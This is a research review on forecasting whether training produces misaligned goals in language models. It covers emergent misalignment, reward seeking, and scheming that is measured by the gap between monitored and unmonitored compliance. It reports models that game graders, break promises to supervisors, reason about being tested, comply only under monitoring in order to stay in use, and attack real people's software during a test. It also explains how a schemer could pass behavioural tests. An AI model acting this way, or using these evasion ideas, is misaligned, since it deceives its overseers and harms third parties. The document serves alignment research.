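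Removing a direction from a model's activations should reduce the behaviour that the direction represents. When Li and colleagues removed a medical model's own direction, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed the direction taken from the insecure-code model, the rate rose to 15.3%. The format of the data partly explains this, since rewriting advice as code with the same content greatly reduced misalignment.

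Some of the effect may not come from harmful content. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, fine-tuned models on unusual but harmless preferences. When models were trained on aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of their coherent answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used insecure code. Fine-tuning may partly erase a model's earlier safety training, whatever the new data contains. This would not easily explain the rate of about 40% that Soligo and colleagues found, but it matters for experiments with rates of around 5%. A forecast should therefore compare harmful data with harmless data that is equally unfamiliar to the model.

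### Forecasts from the training data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to forecast misalignment. Its benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, each about one model, one fine-tuning dataset and one type of failure, such as deception, sycophancy or reward hacking. The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning will significantly increase that failure, by more than harmless fine-tuning would.

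A language model reads the dataset and scores how coherently it encourages the failure in question and how strongly it encourages any failure. A simple statistical model combines these scores with how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments and how often the target model already shows it. The statistical model was fitted to weaker language models and tested on five stronger ones, with new datasets.

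Given one test case in which the failure increased and one in which it did not, the method assigns the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. The leading language models, when asked directly, did so between 48% and 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. The mean squared error of the method's probabilities was 0.134. The failure increased in about 22% of the test cases, so someone who knew this rate and always predicted it would have had an error of about 0.172.

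This benchmark meets several of the standards for a good test, including new data and simple baselines. It uses no learning theory, so theorists can use it as a baseline. If a calculation based on kernels or learning coefficients cannot predict better than a language model that reads the dataset, it may still explain the result but adds little to the forecast. The benchmark's main weakness is that it measures failures with multiple-choice questions. When Chen, Lee and colleagues used their forecasts to filter training data, the models usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

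Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tried to predict how training a model on one value changes its support for others. They first represented each value by the difference in the model's activations between responses that supported the value and responses that opposed it. They then trained models on 49 values separately and measured the effect of each on 66 values. The similarity between two values' representations had a rank correlation of about 0.45 with the measured effects, while the similarity between their written descriptions had a correlation of 0.05. This is further evidence that English descriptions are a poor guide to which goals are close together or simple for a network.

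*Where do LLM values come from?* made similar predictions for the datasets that developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, and describes its results as "somewhat inconclusive". Many values rose and fell together with the model's general tendency to refuse requests, so a method that mostly predicts this tendency can appear to predict dozens of values.

### Why the general solution is cheap

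The general solution is more efficient and stable, and Evans suggests that this advantage comes from pretraining. A chat model plays the part of an assistant, and fine-tuning on harmful advice changes what kind of character that assistant seems to be. Pretraining text rarely contains characters who are malicious about one subject but kind and honest about everything else, so a generally bad character is more probable before fine-tuning starts.

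Pretraining supplies the prior log odds. If generally bad characters were 1,000 times as common in the pretraining data as narrowly bad ones, the prior would favor the general rule by about 10 bits.

Soligo and colleagues found some support for this idea. When the general and narrow solutions changed the model by the same amount, the general one altered its predictions on pretraining text more. This suggests that the general direction matters more for predicting ordinary text. But they ran no pretraining experiments, and they consider the measure poorly defined.

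Experiments that did vary pretraining complicate the explanation. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining data differed in what it contained about AI. Fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets made all four emergently misaligned, including one that had behaved much better beforehand. If the prior comes from text about AI systems, changing that text should have had some effect. The prior could still come from text about people, which is far more common.

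Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, fine-tuned saved copies of a model from different points in pretraining on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly as pretraining went on, even though the model's scores on standard tests were stable. Because the pretraining data was in random order, a prior that only reflected how common each kind of character is in the text should have changed more smoothly. A forecaster would therefore have to measure the exact copy that developers plan to fine-tune, because an earlier one could shift in the opposite direction.

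A controlled test could use small models and artificial text. The experimenter would invent writers who give bad advice on several subjects, and vary how often a writer who is bad on one subject is also bad on the others. After pretraining a model on each version of the text, the experimenter would measure the efficiency of the narrow rule and the general rule, and forecast the point at which fine-tuning switches from the first to the second. If efficiency varied with the text but the switch did not come at the forecast point, efficiency would not determine which rule the model learns.

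### From behaviour to motives

A higher rate of harmful answers does not show which goal, if any, a model pursues. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that fine-tuned models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways. Li and colleagues also found that the harmful behaviour fades with distance from the training data. When they instead prompted a model to be evil, they found no consistent relationship with distance. A model that competently pursued a harmful goal should do so wherever the goal applies, so the fading looks more like a habit spreading to similar inputs than a new goal.

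Reward seeking is a better test of whether anyone can forecast a motive. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define it as behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one coding style and the developer prefers another, and in the other copy's documents the preferences are reversed. The grader gap is the difference between the copies in how often they use a given style:

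$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}(\text{grader prefers it, developer does not})-\text{rate}(\text{developer prefers it, grader does not})$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Across several copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, the gap tended to grow as training continued. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero. The gap measures something close to a motive, but it does not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that wants reward as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues did not predict the size of the gap from the training data.

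*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise treats a motivation as a description of behaviour that helps predict decisions, without assuming that the network contains a distinct mechanism for it. Forecasting a motive then means forecasting what the AI would choose in cases where different motives lead to different choices, such as when the grader and the developer disagree.

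Forecasts for reinforcement learning so far concern reward itself. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) studies what happens when developers change the model that scores responses. Before training, it calculates whether the responses that gain from the change also tend to score well on a separate measure of quality, called the gold reward. If they do, training should raise the gold reward. The forecast ranked six experimental conditions almost correctly over training steps 20 to 30 (rank correlation 0.89). Later in training, the ranking reversed for artificial changes to the scoring model but not for three real upgrades.

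Emergent misalignment suggests a way to frame the forecast for reward seeking. *Physics of RL*, a post about toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward seeking, prompted a discussion of whether to expect training to favor reward seeking over the separate skills a model learns for each environment. One commenter argued that if reward seeking transfers between environments and separate skills do not, training should settle on reward seeking because it achieves the same performance more efficiently. The reply is that the separate skill could still be more efficient within any one environment, and a reward-seeker needs the skill anyway.

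An experiment could test the approach using Højmark and colleagues' grader gap as the outcome. The experimenter could take an early copy of a model, train one version to follow the grader and another to follow the user, and compare how large a change each needs to earn the same reward. The experimenter would then use that comparison to forecast the grader gap after several new training runs, each with a different share of tasks in which the grader and the user disagree.

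## What a prediction about scheming would still need

In experiments on emergent misalignment, a forecaster compares two rules and can find out which one a model learned by asking it questions. Scheming is harder to forecast because there are more outcomes to compare and it is more difficult to tell which one occurred. A capable model might end training with the intended goal, seek reward for its own sake, or scheme. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a further possibility, a patchwork of narrow motivations that together earn high reward, so a forecast should also leave some probability for models that fit none of the three.

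The estimates have to be accurate to within a few bits. Suppose a forecaster calculates that reward seeking is 2 bits ahead of the intended goal and scheming is 1 bit behind it. Leaving the patchwork aside, reward seeking has a weight of 4, the intended goal 1 and scheming ½, which gives scheming a probability of 9%. If the estimate for scheming could be wrong by 3 bits either way, the probability could be anything from 1% to 44%.

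To calculate such figures, a forecaster needs five inputs:

- a specification of each solution
- the differences in complexity between them
- the cost of the extra reasoning that a schemer does
- the effect of pretraining
- a link from an idealized learner to real training.

These inputs overlap. For example, if a pretrained model already represents its grader, reward seeking is a simpler goal for that model. A forecaster who added the full effect of pretraining to the full difference in complexity would then count part of reward seeking's advantage twice.

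### Specifying the three solutions

Researchers can partly specify the solutions through behaviour:

| Situation | Intended goal | Reward seeking | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards what the developers want | Does what they want | Does what they want | Does what they want |
| The grader rewards a mistake | Does what the developers want | Does what the grader rewards | Does whatever is more likely to keep it in use |
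| Developers credibly offer high reward for bad behaviour that they would then train away | Declines | Accepts | Declines |
| The model has a real chance to gain power | Does what the developers want | Unclear | Takes it |

The second row is the basis of the grader gap. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues gave copies of o3 a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time after learning from invented documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For a copy from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

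The grader gap does not distinguish reward-seekers from schemers. The offer in the third row, which comes from the behavioral selection post, could distinguish them, since a schemer would give up future influence by accepting it. But the offer can't distinguish a schemer from a model with the intended goal, so an experimenter would need both tests.

One model can also belong in several columns. Højmark and colleagues treat reward seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of inputs, because a model may think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats. Scheming may also depend on context. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, notes that the original selection model leaves out how an AI's motivations change when it reflects on them. A forecast should therefore state which situations and which point in the model's lifetime it covers.

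Nobody can specify the three solutions in terms of weights, so a forecaster would have to train an example of each one and measure the region of weight space around it.

### Complexity and extra reasoning

No one has published a figure for the difference in complexity between these solutions. It is also unclear which measure of complexity to use. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether deep networks minimize any precise notion of complexity, and if so, whether it is program length, circuit size, the size of the weights or something else. If the right measure is the learning coefficient, the values that Elliott and colleagues measured for agents in the same phase vary far too much to give a difference accurate to a few bits.

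Reward seeking has an advantage over scheming because it avoids the extra reasoning that Carlsmith counted against schemers. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. If training penalizes long answers by lowering the reward by 0.0001 for each written word, for example, a schemer that writes 20 extra words per episode loses 0.002 per episode. In the regret version of the free energy formula, this loss adds up to 2,000 nats over a million episodes, enough to cancel a schemer's advantage of about 145 in the learning coefficient.

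Without such a penalty, or if the model does not have to write the reasoning down, the reasoning behind scheming could put a model at almost no disadvantage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. The thought that good behaviour now leads to influence later is much shorter than the reasoning needed for a 40-minute problem.

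The extra reasoning could also disappear during training. If a schemer does nothing in training except earn reward, it doesn't need the part of the network that connects reward to its other goal. The behavioral selection post suggests that this part may atrophy, leaving a reward-seeker. No existing theory predicts how quickly this would happen.

### Pretraining and real learners

Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model that already has some tendency to reason in each of these ways. The research group Geodesic shows how much the starting point could matter in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. Its model assigns each way of thinking a score θ and a probability p proportional to e<sup>θ</sup>. If a way of thinking earns an average reward of r, and the average over all of them is r̄, training changes its score at the rate

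$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

The factor p<sub>i</sub> appears because training can reinforce a way of thinking only when the model uses it. If two ways of thinking earn equal reward, the one that starts out more common grows faster, so its lead keeps widening.

Suppose a model initially acts on the intended goal in 6% of attempts and on a misaligned goal in 4%. Acting on either goal succeeds and earns a reward of 1. In the other 90% of attempts, the model fails and earns nothing. According to the equation, when the model succeeds in 99% of attempts, it acts on the intended goal in about 91% and on the misaligned goal in about 8%. An ideal Bayesian learner would keep the ratio at 6 to 4, because success is equally good evidence for both goals, and would end at about 59% and 40%. If the starting figures were swapped, the misaligned goal would end at about 91% under the equation,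 and the success rate would rise along the same curve.

The equation averages over all possible attempts, but real training uses only a limited sample at each step. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with an even split went in different directions depending on which attempts were sampled early on. A forecaster would therefore have to predict a spread of outcomes even for a single starting model.

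*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) measured the gap between ideal and real learners in a task where an agent sometimes has to switch its approach. After pretraining, models hedged between staying and switching almost exactly as an ideal Bayesian would. Reinforcement learning made them decisive and usually improved their choices, but it didn't make them better Bayesians. Whether they learned to switch depended on how often the pretraining data contained the switch. Nine of ten runs learned it when it appeared in 1 in 23 decisions, but none of 90 runs did when it appeared in 1 in 232 or fewer.

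This gives some support to theories that treat pretraining as Bayesian, but suggests they will be harder to extend to reinforcement learning. It also suggests that if scheming starts out below some frequency, so rare that training never samples it, its complexity and the number of goals that could motivate it may not matter.

More varied training could lower the threshold. In the mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, an AI's expected reward in each environment depends on how often it reasons about reward and on how well it does with and without that reasoning:

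$$R=p\,s_{\text{reward}}+(1-p)\,s_{\text{local}}$$

If reasoning about reward helps at first and transfers between environments better than local skills do, reward seeking takes over once there are enough environments. The number required rises as the starting probability of reasoning about reward falls, roughly along a straight line on a log-log plot. If the slope were −½, for example, an AI a hundred times less likely to start out reasoning about reward would need ten times as many environments. The post's author calls some of the assumptions unrealistic and has not fitted the mathematical model to a language model.

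Developers can already collect some of the data that a prediction about scheming would need. They can sample a pretrained model many times and count how often its written reasoning mentions the grader or a long-term goal. But the count would miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down, and developers have no tested formula for turning the count into a forecast.

### The observation problem

To check a forecast about scheming, researchers would need to know which trained models scheme. In Cheese in the Corner, experimenters could test the mouse's goal by moving the cheese and watching the mouse, because the mouse could not reason about why the cheese had moved. A schemer that suspects a test has a reason to do whatever a model with the intended goal would do. If it does, the test cannot tell the two models apart.

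Current models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several changes that AISI found in pre-release tests. In one of these tests, 凤凰网 reports, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether this was an evaluation. This doesn't mean that the model believed it was being evaluated, and the figure is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 schemes. But a schemer with similar awareness would have many chances to adjust its behaviour.

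A schemer that behaved well whenever it considered that it might be in a test, and badly in the other 4% of runs, would pass 100 independent tests only about 1.7% of the time. If a model with the intended goal always passes, 100 passes would raise the odds that a model has that goal, rather than being a schemer, by a factor of about 59. But if the schemer always considered the possibility of a test, even a million passes would not change the odds. The value of good test behaviour as evidence therefore depends on how often a schemer would fail to consider that it might be in a test, and researchers cannot measure that rate without first having a schemer.

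Suspicion of being tested also affects models that do not scheme. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an analysis in which Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness inside its models. The awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much, and in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a forecaster can't correct the test results for test awareness.

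Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a security test in which an earlier Anthropic model tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that such people were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, though such behaviour is mainly evidence that the model lacks the intended goal, since attacking openly during a test looks little like scheming.

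Højmark and colleagues avoid part of the problem by changing a model's beliefs through fine-tuning. If the prompt stated the grader's preferences instead, the model might suspect a trap. But a model can still recognize the task itself as a test.

### The impossibility result

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formalizes a closely related problem. Developers train an agent to answer questions, including some whose answers they cannot observe. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable, while an evaluation simulator gives the answer its evaluator would consider most probable. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty and gets every label in the training data right. Both agents then score perfectly on that data, but they disagree about code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

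The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An agent is robustly capable if it acts optimally however the environment's probabilities change. If training does not select among robustly capable agents, then it may produce the simulator, and no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, which a theory of inductive bias would replace. The theorem would not apply if SGD could never produce a simulator. If SGD produced one simulator in a million runs, the conclusion would still be true, since it rules out only certainty, but developers would have little reason to worry. The theorem doesn't give a probability, so it is compatible with both Carlsmith's 25% and Belrose and Pope's 0.1%.

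The other main assumptions make honesty easier to define than it would be for a real model. The agent's picture of the world contains the same variables as the world, the agent is never wrong about what it observes, and each question refers unambiguously to one variable. But a language model may divide up the world in ways that don't correspond to anything in the developers' questions.

A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn to predict them, then every robustly capable agent is a simulator. This may not hold strictly in real training, which never reaches the optimum. By the regret formula, an honest agent that loses a little reward to the evaluator's mistakes can still have more posterior weight than a simulator if its learning coefficient is low enough. So a forecaster needs to know the evaluator's error rate as well as the complexity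 of the solutions. Developers can estimate the error rate on questions they can check, but the mistakes that matter most may be on questions they can't.

### Small models with known goals

Experimenters can avoid part of the observation problem by choosing a goal and training a model to have it. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Kimi K2.6 the goal of maximizing total help to all users over time and taught it how oversight works, without showing it any examples of scheming. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following business rules that made it less helpful, such as recommending an expensive plan to customers who needed only the free one. The model could find out that it was being monitored in every training episode, so it would earn the same reward whether it always complied or complied only when monitored.

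Before reinforcement learning, the model complied 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored, depending on the task. Afterwards the gap was 43 to 95 points. Geodesic's equation suggests that the gap grew because training reinforced the reasoning that came with compliance. The model rarely complied at first, but when it did, its written reasoning was usually about staying in use so that it could help more people. In a control model without the implanted goal, compliance came mostly from a willingness to follow the policy, and the same training produced no gap in two of the three tasks.

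We cannot infer the motive from the size of the gap alone. In the sales task, the control model began with a gap of 35 points, while the model with the implanted goal began with only 10. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues also chose each task's wording partly to get a high share of scheming in the reasoning, so their results do not show how often scheming would arise in ordinary training.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) combined 20 policies in one model. Each policy answered only some of six types of question. Researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on three of the types. The one policy that answered all three took over completely, and accuracy on the other types fell to zero, although those types required the same abilities. In this experiment, the difference in reward was enough to predict which policy would take over.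 A test of a theory of inductive bias would need several policies that all answer the three training types but differ on the others.

No one has yet combined such models with measurements of complexity. An experimenter could train some small models to pursue the intended goal, others to seek reward, and others to comply only under monitoring, then check that they all earn equal reward on a shared set of monitored tasks. The experimenter would estimate each model's complexity on those tasks and use the estimates to forecast which solution new training runs select. The experimenter would know how to classify the example models from how they were trained, and so would not need to trust their answers. Models from the new runs would still have to be tested to see which solution they learned, but small models are less likely to recognize a test.

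If the forecasts succeeded, the procedure should carry over to larger models, and the ranking of the solutions might too, but the odds probably would not. Suppose the complexity difference is 30 nats in a model with a billion weights, and experiments on smaller models show that it grows as model size to a power between 0 and 0.2. At a trillion weights, the difference would be between 30 and about 119 nats, so the odds would be between 10<sup>13</sup> to 1 and 10<sup>52</sup> to 1. The same solution would be favoured throughout this range. If the difference were only 1 or 2 nats, even the ranking could change.

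The difficulty of reasoning would transfer poorly from small models to large ones, because a step that strains a small model may be trivial for a large one. The effect of pretraining would also transfer poorly. A small model that complies only under monitoring may be following a simple cue, without the planning that makes scheming dangerous, in which case its low complexity would be a poor guide to that of a real schemer. An implanted goal may also be stored differently in the weights from one that arises by itself. Results do not always transfer even between existing models. The findings of Mitrani Hadida and colleagues reproduced fully on one Qwen model, partly on a larger one, and not at all on the Nemotron models.

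### Whether a goal is something a theory can predict

Simon and colleagues make the most optimistic case for filling these gaps. They expect a "learning mechanics", a physics of how networks train. They want this theory to start from first principles, make precise predictions, have clearly stated limits, and be simple enough to give insight. They also want it to describe the training process, the internal representations and the final weights in a single account, and to be useful, including as a foundation for safety work.

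Their main reason for optimism is that researchers know the exact equation for each training update and can record every weight, while scientists in most fields have less complete access to what they study. The difficulty is that training is complex, but researchers have already made parts of it easier to understand by studying simplified cases, limits such as infinite width, and regularities that recur across many networks. For example, they can now tune the learning rate on a small model and use it on a much larger one.

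Sceptics point out that decades of work have not produced such a theory. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are a recent object of study, that many more researchers now work on them, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. Sceptics also object that language models are too complicated, and Simon and colleagues answer that theories of small parts can be useful long before there is a theory of the whole. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but it helps less with predicting scheming, because a factor missing from a partial theory can reverse the prediction.

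Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. Proponents reply that breakthroughs will probably come from people working with AI, and that people who oversee AI need a theory they can read. Who finds the theory matters little for forecasting scheming, as long as people can check it.

The most relevant objection here is that a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to describe a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They distinguish a physics, a biology and a psychology of deep learning, put goals under psychology, and describe learning mechanics as the farthest from psychology. They expect the theory to mainly predict coarse aggregate statistics, such as the average loss. They hope that studying the mechanisms inside networks will connect the levels.

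Whether a goal can be an aggregate quantity is an open question. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that a few large-scale quantities determine which kinds of reasoning survive training. The candidates it proposes are the skill each kind provides, how fast that skill improves and how well it transfers. These are averages over many episodes, so a theory of aggregates might predict them. A preference for paperclips over staples looks more like a detail that such a theory would average away. A forecast of scheming may not need that detail, since either preference would lead to the same behaviour.

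Small accidents may also determine which goal training selects, as they did in Geodesic's simulations from an even start. A physicist can predict that a cooling magnet will settle into one of two directions, but not which one. Similarly, a theory might predict that 9% of training runs produce a schemer, and researchers could check this on many small models. A developer who trains one very large model would still know only that it had a 9% chance of being a schemer.
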